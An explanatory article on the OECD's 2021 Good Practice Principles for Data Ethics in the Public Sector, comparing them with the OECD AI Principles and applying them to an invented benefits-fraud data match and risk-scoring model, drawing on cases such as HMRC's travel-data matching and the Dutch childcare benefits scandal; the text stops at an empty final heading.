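# The OECD Good Practice Principles for Data Ethics in the Public Sector (2021)

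## What the ten principles are and how they relate to the OECD AI Principles

The OECD's *Good Practice Principles for Data Ethics in the Public Sector* (2021), or Data Ethics Principles, are ten non-binding principles on how people who work for governments should collect, share and use data. The OECD (Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development) is a forum where 38 member countries compare policies and agree on common standards. Its Working Party of Senior Digital Government Officials, known as E-Leaders, produced the text. The principles apply to any government use of data, with or without an algorithm. One of the ten deals specifically with artificial intelligence (AI) and automated decisions, which are decisions about a person or business that software makes or substantially shapes.

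Most OECD countries already had privacy and data protection laws in 2021, and the OECD presents data ethics as a complement to them. For example, a housing department may be legally allowed to reuse tax records, but its officials still have to decide whether they need the records at all, whether the records describe poor households as well as they describe rich ones, and whom to tell. The OECD was also worried about data sharing, because joining two datasets can weaken privacy protections that worked for each separately, and a new user may break a community's rules without knowing they exist. It intended a shared ethical baseline to help the rules "move with the data".

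The principles are written for public officials in a broad sense, including ministers, judges and anyone who exercises a public function for an agency or a state-owned company. They apply to private suppliers mainly through the contracts that officials sign with them.

Two terms recur throughout the text. The data value cycle is the stages that data pass through, from generation and collection to storage, sharing, use and disposal. Community data are data about or owned by a group, such as an indigenous people or a neighbourhood. The OECD usually mentions community data alongside personal data, which goes further than data protection law, since that law mostly protects individuals.

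### The ten principles

The printed text has no numbers. These follow the OECD's web page on the principles, with the wording simplified.

1. Manage data with integrity, for the public interest and never for private gain.
2. Know and follow the government-wide rules on access to data, sharing and use.
3. Build ethical questions into decisions on data collection, project funding and procurement.
4. Keep control of the data that go into AI systems, and automate decisions only as far as the risk allows.
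5. State the purpose of each use of data, above all personal data.
6. Set boundaries for the collection, sharing and use of data.
7. Be clear, inclusive and open with the people whose data the government uses.
8. Publish open data and source code.
9. Give individuals and communities more control over their data.
10. Answer for the risks of using data, and look for them before they cause harm.

The OECD lists between three and eight actions under each principle. Most describe what officials "should" do, depending on their position and level of responsibility. Unfortunately, the third principle is weaker, stating that officials "might consider" making ethics a condition of funding or procurement. Such conditions could give a non-binding text some practical force.

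The Good Practice Principles for Data Ethics in the Public Sector also names three subjects that E-Leaders could explore further: the collective side of data governance, the environmental impact of data centres, and the abuse of data in election campaigns. Groups and their data appear throughout the ten principles, but the other two subjects are almost absent.

### How officials drew them up

The work goes back to a 2015 meeting of E-Leaders in Tokyo, where government technology leaders agreed that they wanted public sectors to make more use of data, including big data and open data, and that they had to keep public trust while doing so. In 2018 an existing group on personal data ownership and transparency became the Thematic Group on Data-driven Public Sector, led by the Netherlands. At first its members mostly shared experiences of how their governments used data. After E-Leaders met in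 Seoul in October 2018, the participating countries narrowed the group's work to writing common guidelines or principles for data ethics.

The group presented a first version of its "Data Ethics Guidelines" to the OECD's expert group on open government data in June 2019. E-Leaders saw the guidelines in Brussels that September. *The role of data in building trust*, a chapter of a 2019 OECD report on data-driven government, closes with a related list of data ethics guidelines for civil servants. The group's membership grew from ten countries in 2018, counting the Netherlands, to 28 in 2019.

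The OECD Secretariat, the organisation's permanent staff, carried out a gap analysis of existing ethical principles on the use of data, noting the values and issues they raised and picking out points that the new text should take into account. In 2020 and 2021, the group then consulted other OECD departments, the open data experts and a selection of international partners on the text. The OECD credits three officials of the Dutch interior ministry with leadership, and also singles out the contributions of Natalia Domagala of the British Government Digital Service and Omar Bitar of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat.

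The discussion behind the principles was largely among civil servants, though the acknowledgements also list a trade union committee and three organisations that campaign for open contracting, open company ownership and fiscal transparency. They list no body that represents indigenous peoples or people who depend on public benefits, although the text mentions decisions about both groups.

### What force they have

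The OECD classes the Data Ethics Principles as a policy paper, which carries less weight than an OECD Recommendation. According to the notes to the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the Council, the organisation's governing body, adopts Recommendations. They are not legally binding, but they represent a political commitment, and the OECD expects the countries that adhere to them to do their best to carry them out. Countries cannot adhere to the Data Ethics Principles in this way, and the 28 countries in the Thematic Group made no such commitment by helping to write the paper.

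The Data Ethics Principles were meant to help adhering countries carry out the third provision of the OECD Recommendation on Digital Government Strategies, which is about creating a data-driven culture in the public sector. The OECD Council adopted the Recommendation in July 2014. It covers openness and public trust, governance and co-ordination, and the capacity to put digital plans into effect. By July 2023, all 38 OECD members and eight non-members had adhered to it.

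In a report to the Council on how countries had carried out the 2014 Recommendation, the OECD (2024) lists the Data Ethics Principles among the "other OECD standards" that reinforce that Recommendation, along with a similar set of principles on the design of public services. The same paragraph lists two later Recommendations, on data sharing and on digital identity, separately as legal instruments. The Data Ethics Principles therefore have some official recognition but create no duty. They also contain no arrangement for review, whereas the Public Governance Committee, to which E-Leaders report, reviews progress on the 2014 Recommendation and proposed to do so again in five years.

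The OECD acknowledges that publishing non-binding guidelines, and even adhering to them, does "not guarantee real-world implementation". Governments also have to build the principles into how they make decisions and turn them into specific technical rules, for instance on data management. To do so, they first need clear roles, advisory bodies and ways to hold officials to account. At a May 2021 webinar on the principles, the OECD (2021) asked how governments could avoid "data ethics washing", that is, professing ethics without practising it.

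An official may have a legal duty to do what one of the ten principles describes, but that duty comes from national law or from a regulation such as the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation. Governments do not sign the principles, so anyone judging whether a government follows them should look at its own rules, budgets and contracts.

### How they compare with the AI Principles

The AI Principles are the five principles in the OECD Recommendation on AI. The OECD Council adopted them in May 2019 and revised them in May 2024, when they had 47 adherents, including the European Union (OECD, 2024). They cover inclusive growth and well-being; respect for the rule of law, human rights and democratic values; transparency and explainability; robustness, security and safety; and accountability. The OECD addresses them to everyone with an active role in the life of an AI system, including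 companies. The Recommendation also contains five recommendations only for governments, on topics such as research funding and labour markets.

Both texts start from human rights, fairness and privacy, and both call for transparency, risk management, human oversight and accountability for results. Human oversight here means review by an official who can understand, question and overturn a system's output. The Data Ethics Principles acknowledge the overlap and state an intention to concentrate on issues specific to data. The table compares the current wording of the AI Recommendation with the 2021 text on the points where a difference seemed likely.

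| Subject | Data Ethics Principles | AI Recommendation, 2024 text |
|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Policy paper | OECD Recommendation |
| Addressees | Public officials | All who build, deploy or run AI; governments, for policy |
| Data used without AI | Covered | Not covered |
| Purpose of data use | State it and justify it | No equivalent rule |
| Limits on collection | Collect as little personal data as possible | No equivalent rule |
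| Open data | Publish it, along with source code | Consider investing in open datasets for AI research |
| Individual control | Consent, opt-outs, deletion | Autonomy and privacy as general values |
| Officials' conduct | No private gain; protection for whistleblowers | General accountability only |
| Explaining an outcome | Disclose the data and criteria behind a decision | Give plain information on data, factors and logic, where feasible and useful |
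| Robustness and safety | Stop a project if necessary to prevent harm | A full principle, including ways to override, repair or retire a system |

The Data Ethics Principles and the AI Principles overlap more than their titles suggest. Both cover explainability, since under the fourth data ethics principle officials should be open about the inputs and the machine or human processes that led to a decision. Both also cover open data, but for different reasons. The Data Ethics Principles treat publication as a way for citizens to scrutinise government and share in the value of its data, while the AI Recommendation promotes investment in open datasets so that researchers have good material to work with.

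The AI Principles do not address the purpose of data collection or limits on it. This gap matters less because the OECD had long covered both in its Privacy Guidelines, and the AI Recommendation complements its existing privacy standards. The Good Practice Principles for Data Ethics cite those guidelines for both ideas. They extend the ideas to community data and add that governments should consider whether they need the data at all before any project starts. They also acknowledge a conflict with AI, which tends to need far more data than minimal collection would allow, and suggest that officials look for alternatives early on. The rules on officials' conduct also draw on earlier OECD work, on public integrity and conflicts of interest.

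For officials, the most worrying gap in the Data Ethics Principles is robustness and safety. A department could follow all ten and still install a system that fails on unusual cases or that an attacker can manipulate. The audits in the tenth principle, which compare intended with actual outcomes, would reveal some of these failures, but only after they happen. Officials who buy or run AI systems therefore need the AI Principles as well.

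The Data Ethics Principles have less standing than the AI Principles, but they are more demanding on automated decisions about people. The AI Principles call for information that lets those adversely affected challenge an output. The Data Ethics Principles also call for a timely, formal process in which people can challenge the output or the use of the system itself. They identify a class of decisions, including some on access to public services, that should not rest on automation alone.

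The 2021 text's note on AI systems is out of date. It quotes the 2019 definition, which describes machines that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by humans. The OECD Council replaced that definition in November 2023. Under the current one, an AI system infers from its input how to generate outputs, its objectives may be implicit, and its outputs include "content". The word "content" covers generative systems, such as a chatbot that drafts letters to benefit claimants, which fit the old wording awkwardly. It would help officials applying the Data Ethics Principles today to read them with the new definition in mind. The change matters less for automated decisions, since the fourth principle also covers automation that doesn't involve AI.

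### The 2025 Framework for governments

The AI Principles are general enough to apply to a hospital, a bank or a tax office. In September 2025 the OECD published *Governing with Artificial Intelligence*, a study of 200 uses of AI in government, along with a Framework for Trustworthy AI in Government. The Framework is now the OECD's main tool for applying the AI Principles to governments. The OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government* (2026) describes it as a roadmap for doing so, and the OECD's *Unlocking the potential of trustworthy AI in social security* applies it to that field.

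It has three parts, which the OECD's *Enablers, guardrails and engagement for unlocking trustworthy AI*, a chapter of the 2025 study, sets out in detail:

- Enablers are the things a government needs before it can use AI well: governance, data, digital infrastructure, skills, investment, procurement and partnerships.
- Guardrails keep that use within bounds. They include laws, ethical guidance, risk and impact assessments, audits, oversight bodies, and algorithm registers, which are public lists of the algorithms a government uses, with their purpose and a responsible body.
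- Engagement means involving citizens, civil servants and other countries in how governments design and govern AI.

The OECD advises governments to choose which guardrails to adopt based on risk, to drop those that no longer serve their purpose, and to remember that excessive caution also has drawbacks.

The Framework draws very little on the Data Ethics Principles. The chapter cites them once, in the part on data, to support the point that unrepresentative training data can lead to biased algorithms and decisions. The OECD's list of international non-binding instruments among the guardrails includes the AI Principles, the European Commission's ethics guidelines and the guiding principles of the G7's Hiroshima process, but not the OECD's own ten principles for public officials. The omission may only reflect the chapter's focus on AI, and the chapter does not withdraw the 2021 text.

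The Framework treats data mainly as an asset that AI needs, and much of its advice concerns how to obtain more and better data without breaching privacy. It advises officials to ask early on whether AI is the right solution to their problem. The Data Ethics Principles call for asking whether the data are right for the purpose, and a project can pass one test and fail the other. For example, a department might have good reason to use AI to detect benefit fraud but no good reason to give it ten years of claimants' medical records.

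## Applying the principles to a government data project

Suppose a benefits office pays an income-tested housing benefit on 100,000 claims. It wants to find overpayments by comparing each claim with the tax agency's records and the national address register. The comparison produces a list of claims where the records disagree, and staff write to those claimants.

This invented example closely resembles a real project. HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, matched Child Benefit claims against international travel records to find claimants who had moved abroad. The National Audit Office (NAO), which audits government spending for the British Parliament, investigated the project in *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026). A pilot in 2024 went well. In the first full rollout, in autumn 2025, HMRC stopped payments to 23,794 claimants, 59% of whom turned out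 to be eligible. The NAO judged HMRC by British standards, but many of its findings concern steps that also appear in the Data Ethics Principles.

### Before the match starts

The principle on integrity (1) rules out using data for private gain or in ways that undermine human rights. The obvious abuse in this project is an employee looking up a former partner's income. If the office cannot show who opened a given tax record and why, it has not applied the principle.

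The OECD leaves officials to work out what the public interest requires. Here they can choose whether to correct underpayments as well as overpayments, because the tax records will also reveal some people who earn less than they declared and therefore receive too little. It is hard to see how an office that corrects only overpayments is acting with integrity.

Under the principle on rules (2), officials need to know their own responsibilities, the limits on reusing data, and the sanctions for misuse. They should also consult advisory bodies "when needed", which leaves the timing to them. One such body is New Zealand's Data Ethics Advisory Group, which the OECD described in 2019. It consists of seven independent experts and reserves one seat for a member of a Māori group that works on data governance.

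The office should find out exactly what an advisory body has approved. A cross-government board reviewed HMRC's use of the travel data before and after the pilot, but its remit covered only the sharing of data, not what HMRC did with the matches. HMRC then dropped an important check and lengthened a letter. It did not tell the board about these changes, and no rule required it to. The board told the NAO that it would expect to hear of major changes, and it now asks about them every year. A reviewer should therefore compare the approval on file with the project as it now runs.

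Under the principle on purpose (5), the office should first consider whether it needs the data. Instead of using tax records, it could ask all 100,000 claimants to send in payslips every year, but this would burden everyone. HMRC considered a similar alternative and judged that its data match would cause less trouble overall.

If the office goes ahead, its proposal should state the purpose and the legitimate interest behind it. The OECD does not specify how precise the statement must be. A purpose as broad as "reducing fraud and error" would justify almost any dataset, whereas the office can work out which fields and which year it needs from "finding claims where last year's taxed income exceeds declared income by more than €500". Because the tax agency collected the data for another purpose, the two agencies may also have to agree on conditions for reusing it.

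The data must also be fit for that purpose. Tax records may describe last year's income when the benefit depends on this month's, and address registers take time to reflect moves. HMRC's travel data recorded intentions to travel, so a claimant who cancelled a flight could appear to be abroad. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, had the same problem when it found 2,074 federal awards to recipients on a list of excluded parties. The GAO cautioned that these matches alone did not show anything improper and that each case needed its own evaluation, a step that a plan omits if it counts every mismatch as a saving.

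### Designing the match

Under principle 6, on boundaries, officials should collect as little personal data as they can, assess in writing whether the use is justified, and set rules for keeping and deleting data. The benefits office could send the tax agency an identifier and the declared income for each claim and get back only the claims with a large gap, so it would never see other claimants' tax records. In HMRC's project, the Home Office (the interior ministry) similarly did the matching and returned only claimants who seemed to have been away for at least 12 weeks. The benefits office could delete each result once the case is closed and the time for an appeal has passed.

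The OECD leaves the limits to the office, including how many years back the data match may go. Someone has to notice if those limits change. In its pilot, HMRC checked for absences over the previous 12 months, but in the rollout it checked the previous five years. Nobody had planned the change, and HMRC discovered it only after the rollout had begun. The longer period was still consistent with the data-sharing agreement, which suggests that the agreement was too loose.

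The same principle encourages an "agile culture" in which officials can experiment with data and change course quickly. This advice needs some care, because such changes can weaken safeguards. In the pilot, experienced HMRC staff checked payroll records for signs that a claimant was still working in Britain, which removed 12% of the matches before anyone received a letter. Those staff were not available for the rollout, and temporary staff would have found the check too difficult, so a workshop of operational and policy staff moved it to the end of the process. HMRC told the NAO that its staff had "felt empowered" to make such decisions. It had no single senior official in charge. The OECD specifies a "safe and controlled environment" for experiments but doesn't describe the controls. One sensible control would be to require a named senior official to approve any change to the matching rules,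 the checks or the letters.

Principle 3, on decision-making, covers funding and contracts, but its weaker wording leaves the office free to attach no ethical conditions. A finance ministry could pay for a pilot on 5,000 claims and release the rest of the money only after the office reports how much it recovered and how many correctly paid claimants it troubled. HMRC's pilot was projected to save about £14 for every £1 spent, when the British government usually expects at least £3. With a return that high, officials have little incentive to ask further questions. If the funding had depended on the payroll check, a senior official might have had to decide what to do when the experienced staff did not arrive.

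If a private company runs the match, the contract should set a deletion date, give auditors access and forbid the company to reuse the claims for its own products. A business case that covers only finances, or a contract that only repeats the supplier's legal duties, suggests that nobody considered the ethical conditions.

### While the match is running

Under the principle on openness (7), officials should explain in plain language how they use data and what happens to people who refuse. They should also involve the people whose data they use and anyone else the project could harm, paying particular attention to marginalised groups and speakers of minority languages. The office's letter should therefore state which two records conflict, what the claimant can send to settle the matter, and whom to call. HMRC sent claimants who had travelled to the European Economic Area a 14-page letter with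 more than 70 questions instead of a six-page one. It had neither tested the new letter nor consulted its customer service specialists.

Talking to claimants early can also reveal mistakes in the data. Some residents of Northern Ireland flew abroad from a local airport and came home through Ireland, across the land border, so the travel data made it look as if they had never returned. A local advice centre could probably have predicted this. In the invented match, advice centres might warn the office about people in shelters, people who move often, and buildings where several households share an address. The OECD does not specify how much influence such groups should have, or whether officials must hear them before the design is final, but the office has not involved claimants if they first learn of the match when their payments stop.

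Under the principle on publication (8), the office should publish its source code for scrutiny and release data in as much detail as privacy, security and ownership allow. It could publish the number of claims that it flagged and the number that proved correct, by region, age and type of household, without publishing individual claims. It has to choose how fine these categories should be, since a table that shows only two large families in a village may identify them. If the office announces its savings, it should also report its mistakes.

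Principle 9, on control, covers opt-ins, opt-outs, deletion and people's access to their own records. A claimant can't sensibly delete the income record her benefit depends on, but she could see the conflicting records side by side in an online account and correct a wrong address before the office changes her payment. In some countries people can also find out which public bodies have used their data and why, according to the OECD's 2019 chapter on trust. The office must decide which uses of the data people may refuse. It should also avoid making extra copies of personal data, such as a third database of 100,000 people left over from the match. Corrections need to last, because a claimant has no real control if the same wrong address flags her again next year.

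Communities should have control over their data as well. For example, First Nations in Alberta, Canada, have an information governance centre intended to give them ownership of their data and control over access to it. If the office wanted to publish figures on claimants in such a community, it would need the agreement of the community's own institutions.

### After the first results

Under the principle on accountability (10), the office should audit the results of the match regularly and at random. Suppose the match flags 3,000 of the 100,000 claims. If the share of eligible claimants were the same as in HMRC's first rollout, the office would have written to 1,770 people who were receiving the right amount. That share may be somewhat overstated, because HMRC eventually let people confirm their eligibility by telephone without documents. The harm to these people depends largely on whether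 the office stops their payments before they can reply. HMRC originally stopped payments as soon as it opened an enquiry, but since its relaunch in March 2026 it has given claimants at least a month to reply first.

People also need ways to contest decisions and report errors, and the office should count their complaints separately for each project. HMRC had complaint figures only for its Child Benefit work as a whole, and these did not rise. But calls from the affected claimants rose from early October 2025, and HMRC had handled more than 22,500 of them by February. HMRC could not tell the NAO how long it took on average to restore a payment.

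Officials who report misuse or unintended harm should also have protection. A caseworker who notices that most people on the list have done nothing wrong needs someone to tell other than the manager whose targets depend on the list. The OECD leaves the arrangements to governments. If staff don't know where they can safely report a problem, the office probably hasn't set up a channel for doing so.

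Finally, officials should stop a project if that is necessary to prevent further harm. The OECD sets no threshold, so the office should choose one before it sends any letters. It might stop when more than half of the people it has contacted prove eligible. But this rule would have been too slow for HMRC, which stopped opening new enquiries at the end of October 2025. By mid-November it had confirmed only about 45% of the 23,794 claimants as eligible. HMRC had an earlier warning from claimants' calls.

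Starting with small batches and waiting for the results is safer. HMRC's relaunch began with at most 50 new cases a week, and a separate team checked how each one was handled. At that rate, the benefits office would need 60 weeks to work through its 3,000 claims, a delay that would be costly if many of them are overpayments. HMRC estimated that even its troubled first rollout produced gross savings of £60 million.

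### Consent from people who need the money

The OECD wants individuals to be able to "freely give or withdraw consent" to the use of their data. Where a project needs personal data, it also wants officials to get approval from the people concerned or their representatives. But a claimant who needs the benefit to pay the rent will agree to almost any use of her data. If she could refuse without consequences, so could anyone hiding income, and the data match would fail to detect them.

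The OECD acknowledges part of this problem by telling officials to explain the effects of refusing consent, such as a slower decision on access to a service. It does not consider whether someone who can't wait that long is consenting freely.

The best reply is to stop relying on consent for eligibility checks and to protect claimants in other ways. In Britain, a 2025 law allows the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) to require banks to examine accounts for information about a claimant's entitlement to benefits. DWP amended its draft codes of practice after consulting the public, according to its *Government response to the Public Authorities (Fraud, Error and Recovery) Act*. Under its *Code of Practice on Eligibility Verification Notices*, an independent person or body keeps the use of the power under review.

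None of this gives an individual claimant a veto, but it is more honest than a consent form that claimants can't refuse to sign without losing money they need. It also doesn't help a claimant whose payment stops by mistake this month, so the office still needs to give notice and hear appeals. Consent remains useful where claimants can refuse without losing anything, such as when the office wants to use claims for research. The office could also let claimants choose between the match and sending in payslips, provided that the payslips don't take longer.

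### Discrimination that minimal data can hide

Between 2012 and 2023, the Dutch agency that pays student grants scored students to help decide whose addresses to check. It used simple rules based on type of education, age and distance from the parents' home. The rules did not use ethnic origin, but they led to indirect discrimination that went unnoticed for more than ten years. The government later apologised and announced €61 million in compensation.

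*Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) divides the students of 2014 into three groups according to how the rules treated them. In the group that fared worst, the rules labelled 50% of students high risk, and an estimated 41% had a non-European migration background. In the group that fared best, the figures were 3% and 10%. Figures on students' origins from the national statistics office revealed this connection, which the agency's own data could not have shown.

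American agencies have a similar problem. In 2021 President Biden ordered them to check their programmes for racial and other disparities. *The Privacy-Bias Tradeoff* (Gupta, Wu and colleagues, 2023) found that 21 of 25 agencies reported a lack of demographic data as an obstacle. The researchers attribute much of the difficulty to a 1974 privacy law that restricts collecting and linking personal data. Until 2022, if applicants for food assistance did not state their race, officials could record it based on their appearance.

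There are still good reasons to collect little data. A list of benefit claimants by ethnicity could do great harm if it leaked or if a future government misused it. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (2026) points out that such risks fall most heavily on the people the measurement is meant to protect, and that they grow with the amount of data and how long an organisation keeps it.

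The best reply is to separate the people who run the match from those who check it for discrimination. The benefits office could send the statistics office a list of all claims, marking those it had flagged, and receive a table of flagging rates by origin without learning the origin of any claimant. The Dutch statistics office worked in a secure environment, rounded its figures to the nearest ten and withheld results for groups of fewer than ten people. Gupta and colleagues likewise recommend that only the team assessing disparities should have access to demographic data.

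This solution has limits. Holstege and colleagues could only estimate the share of students with a migration background in each group, because they had no individual data. Some agencies cannot link their records, and the American tax authority said it would need a change in the law to link its records to census data. Such an agency could estimate ethnicity statistically, although the usual methods rest on restrictive assumptions. It could also use the clustering tool that Holstege and colleagues tested, which needs no demographic data to look for groups that a system treats differently. The tool can find suspicious differences, but people with legal expertise have to judge whether they amount to discrimination.

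The OECD warns that incomplete data can lead to discriminatory decisions, and it recommends detailed open data to identify inequalities. However, it does not acknowledge that minimal collection may leave officials without data they can break down by group.

### Publishing code without helping people cheat

If the benefits office publishes its code, claimants may learn that it ignores income gaps below €500 and hide an amount just under that limit. The OECD does not mention evasion. It advises opening data only as far as privacy, security and ownership rules allow, but does not put that condition on opening source code.

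Cofone and Strandburg (2019), in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy*, argue that people can game decision-making algorithms only in a narrow range of situations, even when they know a lot about them. Officials can identify those situations by asking how closely the data track what the decision should depend on, how easily people can alter the data, and whether the alteration would lead to a wrong decision. For the invented match, the answers might look like this:

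| Part of the match | Tracks entitlement? | Easy to alter or exploit? | Wrong payment as a result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income reported by employers | Closely | No | Rarely, since someone who really earns less is entitled to more |
| Registered address | Loosely | Yes, by registering at a friend's home | Yes |
| €500 tolerance | No | Yes, by staying just below it | Yes, but only a small one |

The best reply is therefore to publish the code but withhold the tolerance from everyone except auditors. Secrecy would do little to protect the address check, because the office has already told claimants that it compares addresses.

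Publication also has benefits. Spain's government uses the BOSCO program to decide who receives a social voucher. In 2019 the transparency organisation Civio revealed errors in BOSCO that denied aid to eligible people, according to Civio's *Towards transparency of automated decisions*. The government refused to release the source code, citing intellectual property and security. In September 2025 the Supreme Court ordered it to release the code (Civio, 2025). The court held that authorities must weigh specific risks in each case, and that outside scrutiny can help to find and fix weaknesses. It also agreed that people can examine the code without seeing applicants' personal data.

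The ruling has not settled the matter in practice. *Hidden automated decisions for social services* (Vink, 2026) reports that Civio is preparing new requests to challenge administrations that refuse to comply. BOSCO also decides eligibility rather than searching for overpayments, so a court might allow the benefits office to keep its tolerance secret, but the office would find it much harder to justify hiding the rest of the code.

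## Applying the principles to an automated decision

The data match compared facts, so a claimant could see which two records conflicted. Suppose the benefits office now buys a model that learns from past cases and scores all 100,000 claims for the risk of overpayment. A claimant has no way to answer a score of 0.87, because it doesn't identify an error she could correct, such as a wrong address.

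The office pays too much on 1,000 of the 100,000 claims. The model flags 800 of these and misses 200. It also flags 4,950 of the 99,000 correct claims, or 5%. Staff get a list of 5,750 claims, of which only about 14% are overpayments. The supplier could still truthfully call the model 95% accurate, because it classifies 94,850 claims correctly, but a model that flagged no claims at all would be 99% accurate.

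The fourth of the Data Ethics Principles covers systems like this one. Its duties start with the data.

### Data inputs and risk assessment

The OECD wants officials to monitor the quality, suitability and impartiality of a system's input data, and to keep an "evidence trail" so that others can check where the data came from. This is difficult for a risk model because an office only knows about the overpayments it looked for. If its inspectors spent ten years checking single parents, the training data will contain many overpaid single parents, and the model will flag more single parents for inspection. The office should record who picked each past case for inspection and why.

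Random inspections would give cleaner data, but they are expensive. If 1% of claims are overpaid, 1,000 random inspections would find about ten overpayments, far too few to compare groups of claimants. The inspections would still show roughly how often the model flags correct claims.

Officials should also set criteria for assessing the risks of AI. The OECD mentions the sources and quality of training data but specifies no other criteria. For the benefits office, the most important criterion is probably whether payments stop before the claimant can reply, as in the data match. A later manager could switch from sending reminder letters to stopping payments without changing the model, so the office should repeat the assessment when either the software or the consequences change.

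### Decisions that need "unique" human insight

The OECD gives two different descriptions of the decisions that software should not take alone. The opening of the fourth principle covers decisions that "require unique insight into the human condition" and also harm human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Few decisions meet both conditions. The list of actions is much broader, covering decisions that need insight into people's individual, social and economic context, including any that could affect well-being or the public good. Most government decisions fit that description. The example given is a decision on access to public services or eligibility for them.

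The OECD doesn't define "unique", but it apparently means insight that people have and software lacks. Eligibility is an odd example of this because much of it is arithmetic. Software can check whether a claimant's income is below the limit more reliably than a tired official can. A test based on what only humans understand will also cover fewer decisions as software improves.

Someone who loses a housing benefit may lose her home, and the eligibility rules contain words such as "partner" and "household", which depend on facts that no database records. If a woman's former husband is still registered at her flat because he can't find another address, the model will count two adults, while an official who phones her will learn that there is only one.

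A workable rule would be for the office to let software approve or continue payments, but have an official make every decision to refuse, stop or recover one. Officials would then handle the decisions where mistakes do the most harm. The OECD does not make this distinction, and automatic approval has its own risk, because claimants may later have to repay an overpayment.

The OECD says these decisions should not rely "solely" on automated processes, which is a weak requirement because an official who clicks "confirm" 5,750 times would meet it. If payments stop as soon as the model flags a claim, the office would also find it hard to argue that the model only selects claims for review and decides nothing. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a score is itself an automated decision under data protection law if the recipient draws strongly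 on it.

### How much review is enough

Human oversight should be "congruent with the level of risk" to a person, group or business. The OECD gives no scale, so the office has to work one out.

Reviewing the 5,750 flags at 5 minutes per claim takes about 479 hours, or a third of one employee's year. At 30 minutes per claim it takes 2,875 hours, or almost two employees' full year. Five minutes is enough time to spot an income entered twice, but not to phone the claimant and wait for a payslip.

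Suppose the quick review clears 60% of the correct claims on the list and the thorough one clears 95%. The office would wrongly act against 1,980 households after quick reviews and about 250 after thorough ones. The thorough review would take roughly 1.4 extra hours of staff time for each additional household spared. That seems worthwhile if the office is about to stop someone's rent money, but hard to justify if it is only going to send a reminder. These clearance rates are guesses, and a real office would have to measure its own.

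It could also combine the two. If a five-minute look clears half the list and the rest get 30 minutes each, the total is about 1,920 hours. The quick look should only clear claims, never be grounds for stopping one.

### Challenges and explanations

The OECD wants "relevant parties" to have a timely, formal process for making challenges, but doesn't say who those parties are. Since they may challenge the use of the system as well as a single result, they could reasonably include a tenants' association that objects to risk scoring altogether.

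A right to challenge can't replace review. If the office stopped payment on every flag, it would wrongly cut off 4,950 households. If a third of them objected and every objection succeeded, 3,300 would still be without money the office owes them. The people who don't object may be those least able to write a letter or wait on the phone. Rent is due every month, so a three-month procedure comes too late for someone with no savings. The office should keep paying while it considers a challenge and accept that some of the 800 overpayments will continue for a while.

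Officials also have to explain the final decision, and should get expert help if they don't understand a system's output. In the benefits office, a good explanation would state the official's own finding, such as "Your payslips show €400 a month more than you declared." It should not give the score as a reason, but the office should disclose that a model selected the claim and which data the model used. An official who can't state such a finding has no grounds to stop the payment.

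### When reviewers defer to the software

All of this relies on reviewers being willing and able to disagree with the model. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) surveyed 41 such policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them. Worse, having a human reviewer can make a faulty system look acceptable and lead an agency to adopt software it would otherwise have rejected.

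A large experiment supports part of this argument. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) reports how 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with advice from an AI system. They followed a discriminatory system as readily as one designed to be fair, and their oversight did not prevent discrimination. But the participants worked in personnel and banking, and benefits officials may behave differently.

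The evidence on whether people defer to algorithms is mixed. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands, which found that people did not trust an algorithm's advice more than the same advice from a human expert. In one experiment, participants followed advice more readily when it matched stereotypes about a group, whichever source it came from. This pattern did not appear among 1,345 civil servants tested shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, which the researchers suspect had made officials more alert.

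De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied real decisions at a child welfare hotline in Pennsylvania, where a technical fault had produced wrong risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow the wrong scores. They could also compare the scores with the caller's account and the family's records, which a reviewer who sees only a score and a "confirm" button cannot do.

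Green would require agencies to show that their oversight works before they use a system, and would let the public examine the evidence. The benefits office could do this with modest effort. It could slip 100 claims that it knows to be correct into the reviewers' list and count how many they clear. Reviewing these claims would take 50 hours at 30 minutes each. The office could also ask reviewers to write down their own view before they see the score.

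Another useful test is the share of flags that reviewers overturn, which should be about 86% in this example. If they overturn only 30%, the office is acting against at least 3,225 households that did nothing wrong. The oversight in the fourth principle is worth little without such a test and enough reviewers, but the principle does not require governments to run the test or pay for the reviewers.

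### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

About 583,000 Dutch households were receiving childcare benefit when the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the Dutch data protection authority, published its investigation in July 2020. A branch of the tax authority paid the benefit and reclaimed what it considered overpayments. Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) describes the risk classification model that the branch introduced in 2013 to detect incorrect applications. The model scored applications for the risk of inaccuracy, and officials manually examined those it selected.

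One of the risk factors was whether an applicant had Dutch nationality, and people without it received higher scores. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the officials who reviewed high-scoring applications got no information on why the score was high.

The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens found three breaches of data protection law. The tax authority had kept unneeded records of Dutch citizens' second nationalities, used applicants' nationality in the risk model, and used nationality in its search for organised fraud. The regulator judged both uses discriminatory and held that less intrusive methods were available for the model. The model also used a less obvious signal, the age of an applicant's citizen service number, which is low for recent immigrants.

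Two parliamentary inquiries looked beyond the software. *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice", 2020) found that officials had ignored parents' circumstances and reclaimed a whole year's benefit over small errors. The inquiry also blamed parliament for strict legislation and the administrative courts for upholding it. The government resigned in January 2021. *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to People and the Law", 2024) examined Dutch fraud policy more widely and warned that similar scandals could happen.

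The Netherlands was leading the OECD's thematic group while the scandal was coming to light, but it did so through its interior ministry, and the tax authority belonged to the finance ministry. The Data Ethics Principles do not mention the scandal. Their example of eligibility for public services fits it well, but that doesn't prove a connection.

### Where redress stands in 2026

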